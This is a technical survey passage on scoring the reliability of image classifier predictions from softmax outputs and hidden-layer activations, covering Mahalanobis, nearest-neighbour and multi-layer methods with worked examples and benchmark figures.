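# Detecting unreliable predictions from a neural network's hidden activations without training a detector

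## Three kinds of unreliable prediction and how a score is judged

A neural network classifier learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as medical scans into healthy and diseased. Once trained, it gives an answer for every input, including inputs it misclassifies, inputs unlike anything in its training data, and inputs that an attacker has altered. To catch these cases, researchers look for a score for each input that is high when the answer is trustworthy and low when it is not. A system can then reject every input that scores below some threshold, or pass it to a person.

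The simplest scores use only the network's output. Others use its hidden layers, which carry out the intermediate steps of the calculation. Some of these need no examples of failure to learn from, because they compare the hidden layers' values for a new input with the values that ordinary training data produced. Researchers disagree about whether such scores can catch all three kinds of failure and whether they add much to the output alone.

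### From an image to a probability

A network processes an image in layers. The first layer multiplies the pixel values by weights learned in training, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to produce a new list of numbers. The next layer does the same to that list. The numbers that a layer produces for one input are its activations. The features of an input are the activations of one chosen hidden layer, usually the last one before the output, treated as a vector. The output layer turns the features into one raw score per class, called a logit.

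A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

p(class k) = e^(logit k) / (sum of e^(logit) over all classes)

Suppose a classifier has three classes and gives a photograph the logits 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck. The exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 23.80. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of 0.844 for cat, 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for truck, so the prediction is "cat". Raising the cat logit from 3 to 5 increases the probability of cat to 0.976, because the exponential grows so fast.

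Softmax probabilities also always add up to 1 over the listed classes, which leaves no room for "none of these". Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise into a network that classifies handwritten digits. The network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

### Mistakes, unfamiliar inputs and attacks

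An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data. Classifiers get some of these inputs wrong too, and misclassification detection is the task of telling those wrong predictions from the right ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. The network misclassified about 5% of the in-distribution test photographs, and it gave those wrong answers an average probability of 80%.

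An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the training data. The literature divides these inputs into two kinds. Under covariate shift, the input looks different but the network can still choose the correct label, as with a blurry photograph or a cartoon. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a class the network has never seen, so every label it can choose is wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an airplane shown to a classifier that knows only cats and dogs. The classifier may label the airplane a cat or a dog with high confidence if the airplane happens to have the features that separate cats from dogs.

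An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make the network err, while a person still sees the same thing. In *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) attacked two image classifiers with projected gradient descent, a standard method, changing no pixel by more than 8 of its 255 brightness levels. The attack turned 95% of one network's correct answers into wrong ones, and 89% of the other's.

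These categories overlap, and a classifier for cats and dogs shows how:

| Input | Same source as the training data? | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary photo of a cat | Yes | Cat | Reliable |
| An ordinary photo of a small, fluffy cat | Yes | Dog | In-distribution mistake |
| A heavily blurred photo of a cat | No | Cat | OOD, yet correct |
| A photo of an airplane | No | Dog | OOD, and bound to be wrong |
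| A photo of a cat with altered pixels | No | Dog | Adversarial |

It is unclear whether a good detector should reject the blurred cat. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) distinguish an input's failure label, which records whether this classifier got it wrong, from its outlier label, which records whether it comes from outside the training distribution. Their example is a classifier for apes and bears that is shown apes of breeds missing from its training data. Whether such an ape counts as an outlier is a judgment call, but the failure label depends only on whether the classifier called it an ape. They complain that most researchers working on OOD detection say they aim to catch failures but measure how well their methods catch outliers.

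Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, found a real case in which the two labels differ. They zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich that a network had classified correctly, and the network still answered "ostrich" with a probability of 98%. Before the zoom, three well-known OOD scores ranked the photograph above 99% of pictures from unfamiliar classes. Afterwards, two of them, both computed from hidden features, ranked it above fewer than 62%. That drop correctly signals a changed input, but it is a false alarm if the goal is to detect wrong answers.

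Adversarial inputs also fit more than one category. They cause wrong answers by definition, and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists adversarial changes as a form of covariate shift. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) points out that this shift is artificial and usually aimed at one specific model, unlike blur or bad weather.

Definitions of OOD also vary between studies. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts a blurry image of a dog as in-distribution because "dog" is one of the training classes. The definition above depends on an input's source, so it counts the same image as OOD.

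### Near, far and the image sets

OOD inputs also differ in how far they lie from the training data. Near-OOD inputs resemble the training classes, unlike far-OOD inputs. For the ape and bear classifier, Jaeger and colleagues class a meerkat as near-OOD and a photographed house number as far-OOD.

Researchers rarely collect OOD inputs from scratch. They train a network on one public image set and borrow another as the unfamiliar material. Five sets recur throughout this literature:

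- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number of photographs, spread over 100 finer classes.
- ImageNet, in its usual version, has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.
- SVHN consists of house numbers cropped from street photographs.
- Places365 consists of photographs of scenes, indoors and outdoors.

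For a network trained on CIFAR-10, OpenOOD v1.5 counts CIFAR-100 as near, since both show distinct objects, and SVHN and Places365 as far. Zhang and colleagues had to remove 1,305 Places365 images from the benchmark because their content overlapped with the CIFAR classes. ImageNet's thousand classes cover so much that they sorted its test sets by difficulty instead of meaning, and called a set near if it was hard for existing detectors. They put iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, in the far group, but *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) puts it in the near group. A claim about "near-OOD performance" on ImageNet is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which sets were used.

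### The baseline score

The obvious score is the probability of the predicted class, which the network already outputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using this score, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP). In the worked example above, the MSP is 0.844. A system that uses it accepts predictions with a high MSP and rejects those with a low one.

MSP can be inaccurate as a probability and still useful as a score, because a score only has to put inputs in the right order. Although random noise received 91%, real digits mostly received higher probabilities, and a real digit outscored a sample of that noise about 90% of the time. A correct prediction outscored a wrong one 93% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 87% of the time on the harder CIFAR-100. A decade later, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still describe MSP as the standard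 reference point for OOD detection. The added complexity of a score computed from hidden layers is justified only if it improves on MSP.

### Two ways to mark a score

The percentages in the last paragraph are values of the most common measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen good input has a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

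A deployed system needs a threshold, and the second measure uses one that 95% of the good inputs pass. The false positive rate at 95%, or FPR at 95%, is the share of bad inputs that also pass, so lower is better. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced an OOD score called ODIN, defines the measure this way.

The two measures can give very different impressions of the same detector. Take twelve inputs with these scores:

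| | Scores |
|---|---|
| Eight good inputs | 0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.88, 0.52 |
| Four bad inputs | 0.81, 0.74, 0.60, 0.35 |

Pairing each of the 8 good inputs with each of the 4 bad ones gives 32 pairs. The top seven good inputs score higher than all four bad ones, which makes 28 correctly ordered pairs. The good input at 0.52 scores higher than only the bad one at 0.35, which adds one more. The AUROC is therefore 29/32, or about 0.91. This falls in the band that Hendrycks and Gimpel label "excellent", though they admit the labels are debatable.

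To accept at least 95% of the good inputs, the system must accept all eight, since seven would be only 87.5%. This lowers the threshold to 0.52. Three of the four bad inputs score above that, so the FPR at 95% is 75%. One good input with an unusually low score greatly increased the FPR but barely reduced the AUROC.

Real detectors can also have a high AUROC and still accept many of the inputs they should reject. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) tested ODIN on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the unfamiliar images. The AUROC was 0.90, yet the threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 51% of the SVHN images. Capelli and colleagues report a similar result for MSP as a detector of ordinary mistakes on CIFAR-100. For one of their networks, MSP had an AUROC of 0.90 but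 accepted 57% of the wrong answers.

Neither measure accounts for how rare bad inputs are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are bad, and a detector accepts 95% of the good ones and catches half of the bad ones. It rejects 495 good inputs and 50 bad ones, so about nine in ten rejections are false alarms.

Published figures can mislead in two ways. First, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that some studies treat in-distribution inputs as "positive" and others treat OOD inputs as positive. The AUROC is the same either way, but the FPR changes its meaning. With OOD as positive, as in OpenOOD v1.5, the threshold is set to catch 95% of the bad inputs, and the FPR is the share of good inputs wrongly rejected. In the toy set, this means rejecting everything up to 0.81, including one good input in eight. The FPR is then 12.5%, although the same scores gave 75% under the other convention. A threshold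 that accepts 95% of good inputs is more practical because anyone can set it from ordinary data alone, while one that catches 95% of bad inputs requires examples of bad inputs.

The AUROC also depends on which predictions count as good. Yang and colleagues used MSP to score ImageNet photographs and photographs of unfamiliar classes. Averaged over 13 networks, the AUROC was 0.80 when every ImageNet photograph counted as good. With the same scores, it was 0.87 when misclassified ImageNet photographs counted as bad, along with the photographs of unfamiliar classes.

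### How much supervision a score uses

Methods also differ in what they need to see before they can score anything, and comparisons between them are often unfair for this reason. There are four degrees:

- No labels. The method sees ordinary training inputs and nothing else. One example for text, which Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, describe and then try to improve on, averages a language model's activations over each training text, fits a single bell-shaped distribution to the averages, and scores a new text by its distance from the centre.
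- Class labels only. The method also knows which class each training input belongs to. The basic form of the Mahalanobis detector, which measures distance to the nearest class average, works this way, and so does MACS, the method of Capelli and colleagues, which compares an input's path through the layers with the usual path for its predicted class.
- Tuning on failure examples. The formula is fixed, but somebody chooses a few settings by checking which values work best on known mistakes, OOD inputs or adversarial inputs. ODIN has two such settings.
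- A detector trained on failure examples. A second model learns from inputs already marked as good or bad. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) reserves the word "supervised" for this arrangement.

A strictly training-free score uses no examples of failures, and either no labels or only class labels. Researchers can easily break this rule without noticing. According to Zhang and colleagues, the studies that introduced ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector chose settings using the same samples on which they reported results. OpenOOD v1.5 instead reserves some OOD images for tuning, from categories that do not appear in the test. It also reports that in the first version of OpenOOD, the OOD images available for training shared categories with those in the test, so a detector trained on them was only learning to recognise classes it had already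 seen.

Researchers use "unsupervised" in different senses. Often it describes a method that used class labels but saw no failure examples. Capelli and colleagues call MACS unsupervised in this sense, and Hofmann and colleagues likewise use the word for methods without any OOD data. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use it for methods that saw no class labels, so they classify the Mahalanobis detector as supervised. "Training-free" is also used loosely. Gillis and Trappenberg apply it to any score that leaves the classifier unchanged, including ODIN, which has settings to choose.

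## Measuring distance from the training data in a hidden layer

One common training-free method is to record where the training data lie in a hidden layer, then measure how far a new input falls from them. The main argument for this approach is that softmax can give one class a probability near 1 even when the input is far from all the training data, while the distance for such an input is large by definition.

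### Certainty far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that many ReLU networks become almost completely certain as an input moves far enough from the training data. ReLU is a nonlinear function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Inside each region, every logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant.

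Multiplying all the values of an input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves, where every logit changes at a steady rate. Unless the leading classes share exactly the same rate, which Hein and colleagues find hard to imagine in a normally trained network, one class's lead grows without limit. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so the probability of that class approaches 1. Dividing all the logits by a constant, one of ODIN's two adjustments, does not help because the gaps still grow without limit.

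On the same inputs, however, the distance from the training data in the last hidden layer grows without limit. The logits are weighted sums of the features plus constants, so they can grow without limit only if the features do too. Radial basis function networks compute their logits from distances between the input and the training examples. Hein and colleagues also proved that, far from the data, such a network gives every class nearly the same probability.

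Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. It shows that softmax confidence does not necessarily fall as inputs become less familiar, but experiments are needed to determine how often this causes problems with real photographs. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) repairs the outputs by adding an extra class whose probability exceeds all the others far from the data. Unlike a distance score, this method requires changing the classifier.

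### Class means and a shared covariance

The best-known distance score is the Mahalanobis detector, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced for both OOD and adversarial inputs. Its basic form uses one layer and needs a single pass over the training data:

1. Compute the feature vector z of every training input.
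2. Average the vectors of each class c to get the class mean μ_c.
3. Subtract from each vector the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all the differences together. This matrix records how much the features vary in each direction around their class means.

For a new input with features z, the detector computes a distance to every class mean and takes the smallest:

d_c(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

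score = −(smallest d_c(z) over all classes)

Because of the minus sign, a higher score indicates a more trustworthy prediction. The formula gives a squared distance, with each direction measured in units of its own spread. If the features vary independently, it reduces to the sum, over all features, of the squared difference from the class mean divided by that feature's variance. The same difference therefore adds more to the distance for features that vary less in the training data. We call d_c the scaled distance in the rest of this section.

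Using the same covariance for every class links this score to softmax. Suppose that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions, with a separate mean for each class but the same covariance. Suppose also that class c makes up a share β_c of the data. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of class c:

p(c given z) = β_c e^(−d_c(z)/2) / (sum over all classes k of β_k e^(−d_k(z)/2))

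Multiplying out the scaled distance gives three terms:

d_c(z) = zᵀΣ⁻¹z − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction. What remains is a softmax with these logits:

logit_c = μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log β_c

This is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is what a classifier's output layer computes. The cancelled term is what makes the distance grow in every direction. Under this model, then, the class probabilities lose information that the features contain about how typical an input is.

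Since Gaussian features with a shared covariance lead to a softmax classifier, Lee and colleagues suggest that the features of a trained softmax classifier "might also" be Gaussian. They are right to be cautious, because other feature distributions also lead to softmax. As indirect support, they found that assigning test images to the class with the smallest scaled distance was about as accurate as the network's own predictions on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

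### Atypical inputs and undecided ones

An example with two features shows how the distance and the class probability can disagree. Class A has its mean at (0, 0) and class B at (4, 0). Both have a variance of 1 in the first feature and 0.04 in the second, and they are equally common. Consider the points (0, 1) and (2, 0):

| | Point (0, 1) | Point (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled distance to A | 0²/1 + 1²/0.04 = 25 | 2²/1 + 0²/0.04 = 4 |
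| Scaled distance to B | 4²/1 + 1²/0.04 = 41 | 2²/1 + 0²/0.04 = 4 |
| Mahalanobis score | −25 | −4 |
| Probability of A | 0.9997 | 0.5 |

The point (0, 1) is only one unit from the mean of A, but in a direction where the training data barely vary. Its scaled distance from that mean is 25, and with two Gaussian features, only about four in a million members of a class lie at least that far out. The classifier still gives A a probability close to 1, because the second feature adds 25 to the distances from both classes, which cancels when they are compared. The point (2, 0) is fairly typical, since about one class member in seven lies at least that far out, but the classifier gives both classes equal probability because the point is exactly halfway between them.

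A detector of unfamiliar inputs should reject (0, 1) first, while a detector of ordinary mistakes should reject (2, 0) first, because half of the in-distribution inputs at that point belong to the other class. Using the Mahalanobis score means rejecting (0, 1) first, and using MSP means rejecting (2, 0) first. Li and colleagues base a broader objection to distance scores on this mismatch.

In its basic form, the Mahalanobis detector was somewhat better than MSP at recognising unfamiliar images. Lee and colleagues trained a 34-layer ResNet, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 and used SVHN as the unfamiliar set. The AUROC was 0.90 with MSP and 0.94 with the Mahalanobis detector. At the threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 test images, MSP also accepted 68% of the SVHN images and the Mahalanobis detector accepted 45%. ODIN accepted only 13%, but they had tuned it on OOD images. They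 got the much better results their paper is known for by altering the input and combining several layers with trained weights.

### Subtracting what all classes share

A scaled distance adds up deviations in every direction, including directions unrelated to the difference between classes. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) traced the detector's weakness on near-OOD inputs to this sum. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar set. The CIFAR-10 images lay clearly farther out than the CIFAR-100 images in the 120 directions where the features varied most. In the remaining directions, both sets lay about equally far out, yet those directions contributed a large part of the total distance, and the detector's AUROC was only 0.75.

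They reproduced the problem in a simulation with 1,024 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. Two familiar classes differed only in the first feature, where their means were −1 and 1. The unfamiliar points had means of −3 and 3 in that feature, so they were typically eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, which added about 64 to their scaled distance. The other 1,023 features added about 1,023 to every point's distance, and this amount varied between points with a standard deviation of about 45. This variation hid much of the difference, and the AUROC was 0.83 even though the first feature alone separated the familiar and unfamiliar points perfectly.

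Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis score, fits one more Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring the class labels. If d_0(z) is the scaled distance under that Gaussian, the new score is:

relative score = −(smallest value of d_c(z) − d_0(z) over all classes)

A direction in which the classes do not differ contributes almost equally to both distances, so subtracting one distance from the other nearly removes its contribution. Apart from a constant and a factor of two, the difference is the logarithm of the ratio between the features' likelihood under the best-fitting class and their likelihood under the training data as a whole. In the simulation, the AUROC rose to 1.

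The improvement on real data was smaller. Ren and colleagues trained networks from scratch and tested them on three near-OOD tasks, counting all test inputs from the training classes as good. In the genomics task, a network trained on DNA sequences from 10 classes of bacteria also receives sequences from 60 other classes.

| Training data and unfamiliar data | Plain distance, AUROC | Relative distance, AUROC | MSP, AUROC |
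|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.749 | 0.810 | 0.801 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.885 | 0.897 | 0.893 |
| Genomics | 0.531 | 0.690 | 0.665 |

The relative score clearly beat the plain distance in two of the three tasks, but on the photographs it beat MSP by less than one percentage point. The two-point example suggests one reason. A Gaussian fitted to both classes together has mean (2, 0) and variances of 5 in the first feature and 0.04 in the second, so d_0 is 25.8 for the point (0, 1) and 0 for the point (2, 0). Their relative scores are 0.8 and −4, which puts them in the same order as MSP does. The second feature cancels out, so the relative score doesn't reflect how unusual (0, 1) is. It can still detect an input that lies far out along the direction separating the classes, as in the simulation.

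The correction also matters less when the features are already organised around the classes. Ren and colleagues tested a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a series of patches, already trained on a large image collection. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one, the plain distance had an AUROC of 0.67 and the relative distance 0.80. After fine-tuning, or further training, on CIFAR-100, the plain distance had an AUROC of 0.94 and the relative distance 0.93. They suspect that fine-tuning removes many of the features that do not help separate the classes.

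Genomics was an exception. Even after fine-tuning, the plain distance scored 0.56 and the relative one 0.72. More training could also make the plain distance worse. In the genomics network trained from scratch, test accuracy rose from 82% to 86% between 50,000 and 500,000 steps, but the AUROC of the plain distance fell from 0.66 to 0.53. The relative score became steadier as training continued.

### Distance to the nearest training inputs

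Another approach avoids the Gaussian assumption altogether. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied a statistical test of normality to the features of each class and found that none of the classes passed. They proposed storing the training features themselves and measuring the distance to the k-th nearest one. The features first have to be scaled to length 1, which means dividing each vector by its own length. The vector (3, 4), for instance, has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). If z is the scaled vector of the new input and z_(k) is its k-th nearest scaled training vector, the score is:

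score = −‖z − z_(k)‖

This method uses no class labels, and its only setting is k. Sun and colleagues set k to 50 on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet. A larger k prevents a few stray training images from making an unfamiliar input look familiar.

Scaling the feature vectors reduced the FPR at 95% by 61 percentage points in an ImageNet network. Familiar images tended to have longer feature vectors than unfamiliar ones, and two long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. Therefore, without scaling, familiar images could lie farther from their neighbours than unfamiliar images did.

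On a network trained on CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues compared the scores on five sets of unfamiliar images. The average FPR at 95% was 58% for MSP, 38% for the Mahalanobis distance and 29% for the nearest-neighbour distance, but results varied widely between sets. The Mahalanobis distance did better than the nearest-neighbour distance on SVHN, where its FPR was 9% compared with 28%, and worse on Places365, where its FPR was 84% compared with 48%.

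The same caution applies to the ImageNet results, which come from a 50-layer ResNet tested on four unfamiliar sets. MSP accepted 67% of the unfamiliar images on average, and the nearest-neighbour distance accepted 55%. Nearly all of that lead came from Textures, a set of images of surfaces and patterns, where MSP accepted 68% and the nearest-neighbour distance 11%. On iNaturalist and Places365, the nearest-neighbour distance did slightly worse than MSP. The Mahalanobis distance accepted 87% on average, and its AUROC of 0.55 was close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

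Results improved when Sun and colleagues trained the network with a contrastive method, which pulls together the features of images from the same class. The nearest-neighbour distance then accepted 38% of the unfamiliar images and the Mahalanobis distance 63%. So how well a distance score works depends heavily on the classifier's training, even though the score itself requires no training.

Searching more than a million stored vectors added only about 3 milliseconds per image to the 7 that the network needed. Using a random 1% of the training images worked about as well as using all of them.

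An older score also uses neighbours but measures something else. Mandelbaum and Weinshall (2017), in *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers*, give each of the k nearest training inputs a weight of e^(−distance), and compute the share of the total weight that belongs to the predicted class:

score = (weight of neighbours in the predicted class) / (weight of all k neighbours)

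Suppose the prediction is "cat" and the three nearest training inputs are two cats at distance 1 and a dog at distance 2. The weights are 0.368, 0.368 and 0.135, so the score is 0.84. If all three neighbours were 10 units farther away, every weight would shrink by the same factor and the score would still be 0.84. The score measures how much the neighbours agree with the prediction. Like a softmax probability, it can be high for an input far from all of them. Mandelbaum and Weinshall used it to predict classification errors and to detect new classes. It worked best when they changed how they trained the network.

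### Scaling features before measuring the distance

The Mahalanobis distance did not do this poorly on ImageNet with every network, and Müller and Hein (2025) set out to explain why its performance varied so widely in *Mahalanobis++*. One of their main cases is SwinV2-B, a transformer that classifies 87.1% of ImageNet test photographs correctly. Their unfamiliar images came from NINCO, whose makers had removed any images that belonged to ImageNet classes. With SwinV2-B, the Mahalanobis distance accepted 58.2% of the NINCO images at the threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet photographs. It accepted only 31.3% with a less accurate vision transformer (84.5%).

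The Gaussian assumption fit the second model much better than the first. If the features of a class were Gaussian, their lengths would cluster tightly around one value, because random variation in many directions largely averages out. In SwinV2-B the lengths varied far more, both within and between classes. The spread of individual classes also differed strongly from the shared covariance matrix, which is an average over all classes and is therefore too wide for compact classes and too narrow for spread-out ones.

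As a result, the length of the feature vector distorted the score. In SwinV2-B, images with short feature vectors had small scaled distances whether or not they were familiar, so the detector accepted many unfamiliar images with short vectors. Müller and Hein confirmed this by changing the length of unfamiliar images' vectors. Shortening the vectors made the images harder to detect, and lengthening them made the images easier to detect.

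Mahalanobis++ scales every feature vector to length 1 before computing the class means, the covariance and the distances. It changes nothing else and needs no failure examples. It was tested on 44 publicly available ImageNet models, using five sets of unfamiliar images from the OpenOOD benchmark: NINCO, iNaturalist, SSB-hard, OpenImages-O and Textures. The table gives the FPR at 95%, with ImageNet photographs as the good inputs.

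| Model and unfamiliar data | MSP | Plain distance | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 44 models, five sets | 52.7% | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| Average of 44 models, NINCO | 58.9% | 53.8% | 42.9% |
| SwinV2-B, NINCO | 48.2% | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L, NINCO | 38.7% | 34.6% | 18.4% |
| The 84.5% accurate vision transformer, NINCO | 56.8% | 31.3% | 35.7% |

For SwinV2-B, the detector was worse than MSP before scaling and clearly better after it. The 18.4% for ConvNeXtV2-L, a large convolutional network, was the lowest rate on NINCO for any combination of model and score in the study, but it still means the detector failed to flag nearly one unfamiliar image in five.

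Scaling improved the average result over the five sets for 41 of the 44 models. Two of the three exceptions, including the one in the table, were vision transformers trained with a particular combination of image alterations and regularisation. Müller and Hein found that the feature lengths of these models already roughly matched those expected under a Gaussian, so there was little to correct. On CIFAR-100, scaling lowered the average rate over eight networks from 52.5% to 44.1%.

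Across the study's 44 models and five sets, the nearest-neighbour distance accepted 48.9% of unfamiliar images on average, more than the plain Mahalanobis distance. This reverses the ranking Sun and colleagues found on their own networks. Scaling also reduced the share accepted by the relative Mahalanobis score, from 41.8% to 38.9%, but the plain Mahalanobis distance accepted fewer once it was scaled too.

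Scaling has a theoretical drawback, because two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so the distance can no longer grow without limit as an input moves away from the training data. In practice, scaling made the detector better on extreme inputs. Müller and Hein tested 17 kinds of synthetic image, such as noise and plain colours, and counted a kind as a failure if the detector accepted at least 10% of its images. With SwinV2-B, the detector failed on 10 kinds using the plain distance and on none after scaling. Images with little variation often produce short feature vectors, which explains why the plain distance missed them.

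The later paper *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) also scales features to length 1, and it adds 0.00001 to each variance in the covariance matrix. The distance calculation divides by these variances, so without this addition, a direction with almost no variation could dominate the result or make the calculation impossible.

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, divide each vector by its length raised to a power β. A β of 0 leaves the features unchanged, and a β of 1 scales them to length 1, as in Mahalanobis++. The best value varied widely with the model and the unfamiliar set, so length 1 is not always the best choice. They choose β without any OOD inputs, using two properties of the ordinary features: the number of directions in which neighbouring features vary, and how quickly the variation within classes falls off from the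 strongest direction to the weakest.

On 12 transformer models, again averaged over the five OpenOOD sets, the share of unfamiliar images accepted was 37.2% for the plain distance, 36.0% after scaling to length 1 and 35.3% with the chosen β. Scaling helped much less than in the study by Müller and Hein, probably partly because the 12 models included no SwinV2 or ConvNeXt networks, for which scaling had often helped most. Scaling to length 1 is therefore a good default, but its benefit on a new model is hard to predict from an average.

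*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) keeps the scaling and adds the variance of an input's distances to all the class means. This variance is high for a familiar input, which usually lies close to one class mean and far from the rest. An unfamiliar input tends to be far from all of them, without a clear nearest class. In the two-point example, the distances of (0, 1) are 25 and 41, with a variance of 64, while those of (2, 0) are both 4, with a variance of 0. With the added term, an input counts as more familiar if it is clearly closer to one class than to the others, which the smallest distance alone does not measure. The combination beat every other Mahalanobis variant that Kim and Yoon tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and it beat all the other scores on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

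They attribute the pattern to neural collapse, in which, late in training, the features of each class tend to contract around their mean while the class means spread out to equal distances from one another. Placing 1,000 class means at equal distances requires at least 999 dimensions. ViT-B, a common vision transformer, has only 768 features, so its ImageNet class means cannot all be equally far apart, and the variance separates familiar from unfamiliar images less well.

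## Comparing the path through many layers with the predicted class

A distance score usually uses one layer near the end of the network. Lee and colleagues got better results by adding earlier layers, but they used failure examples to set each layer's weight. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors and MACS combine many layers without failure examples. They check whether each layer's activations fit the final prediction.

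### The case for reading earlier layers

Papernot and McDaniel (2018) argue in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* that earlier layers could reveal a mistake even when the last layer assigns high confidence to the wrong class. Suppose a network labels a photograph of a cat "dog". At some layer, the activations must have stopped resembling those of cats and begun to resemble those of dogs, a switch that a correct prediction doesn't require.

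This argument is weak for the first few layers, because they don't group images by class. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering* (Liu and Arık, 2020) clustered the activations of a CIFAR-10 network. In an early layer, a cat and a frog were in the same cluster because they had similar outlines and greyish-green colours. Clusters in the last layer examined often held images of a single class.

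*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) provides better evidence by measuring how early a network's prediction settles. Baldock et al. classified each image by the labels of its 30 nearest training images at the input, at several hidden layers and at the softmax output. An image's prediction depth is the earliest layer at which this classification, and every later one, matches the network's final prediction. The researchers trained 250 networks on each of four image datasets, each time holding out a random tenth of the training images. Predictions for held-out images were more likely to be correct when they settled in earlier layers.

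Some images settled early, yet nearly every network gave them the same wrong label. Early settling mainly predicts that other networks of the same kind would give the same answer, which is usually right.

The typical depth also varied with the task. Predictions settled earliest on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and latest on CIFAR-100. A detector that required every layer to agree with the output would therefore reject many correct answers on a hard task. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors and MACS avoid this by comparing the agreement for each new input with the amount typical of ordinary data.

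### Counting the neighbours that disagree

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors looks up the training inputs closest to a new input at every layer and checks their labels. It needs the labelled training set and a smaller calibration set, which consists of labelled inputs from the same source that the network did not train on. The procedure has four steps:

1. At each layer, find the k training inputs whose activations are most similar to those of the new input x.
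2. For each class j, count the neighbours with a different label and add up the counts over all layers. Papernot and McDaniel call this total the nonconformity, α(x, j).
3. Compute the same total for every calibration input, using its true class.
4. For each class j, compute p_j(x), the share of calibration inputs whose total is at least as large as α(x, j).

The method predicts the class with the largest p_j(x), which can differ from the network's own prediction. This largest value is the credibility, the score used for detection. A low credibility means that few ordinary inputs have as many neighbours that disagree with their class as x does.

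Suppose there are three layers, five neighbours per layer and ten calibration inputs with totals of 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9. The table compares an ordinary cat with an unfamiliar animal. "Cat" is the best-supported class for both.

| | Cats among the five neighbours, layers 1 to 3 | Neighbours that disagree | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 3, 4, 5 | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 | 4/10 = 0.4 |
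| Unfamiliar animal | 1, 2, 4 | 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 | 1/10 = 0.1 |

In the last layer, four of the unfamiliar animal's five neighbours are cats, so that layer alone would give little sign that the prediction is unreliable. Most of the disagreement comes from the first two layers.

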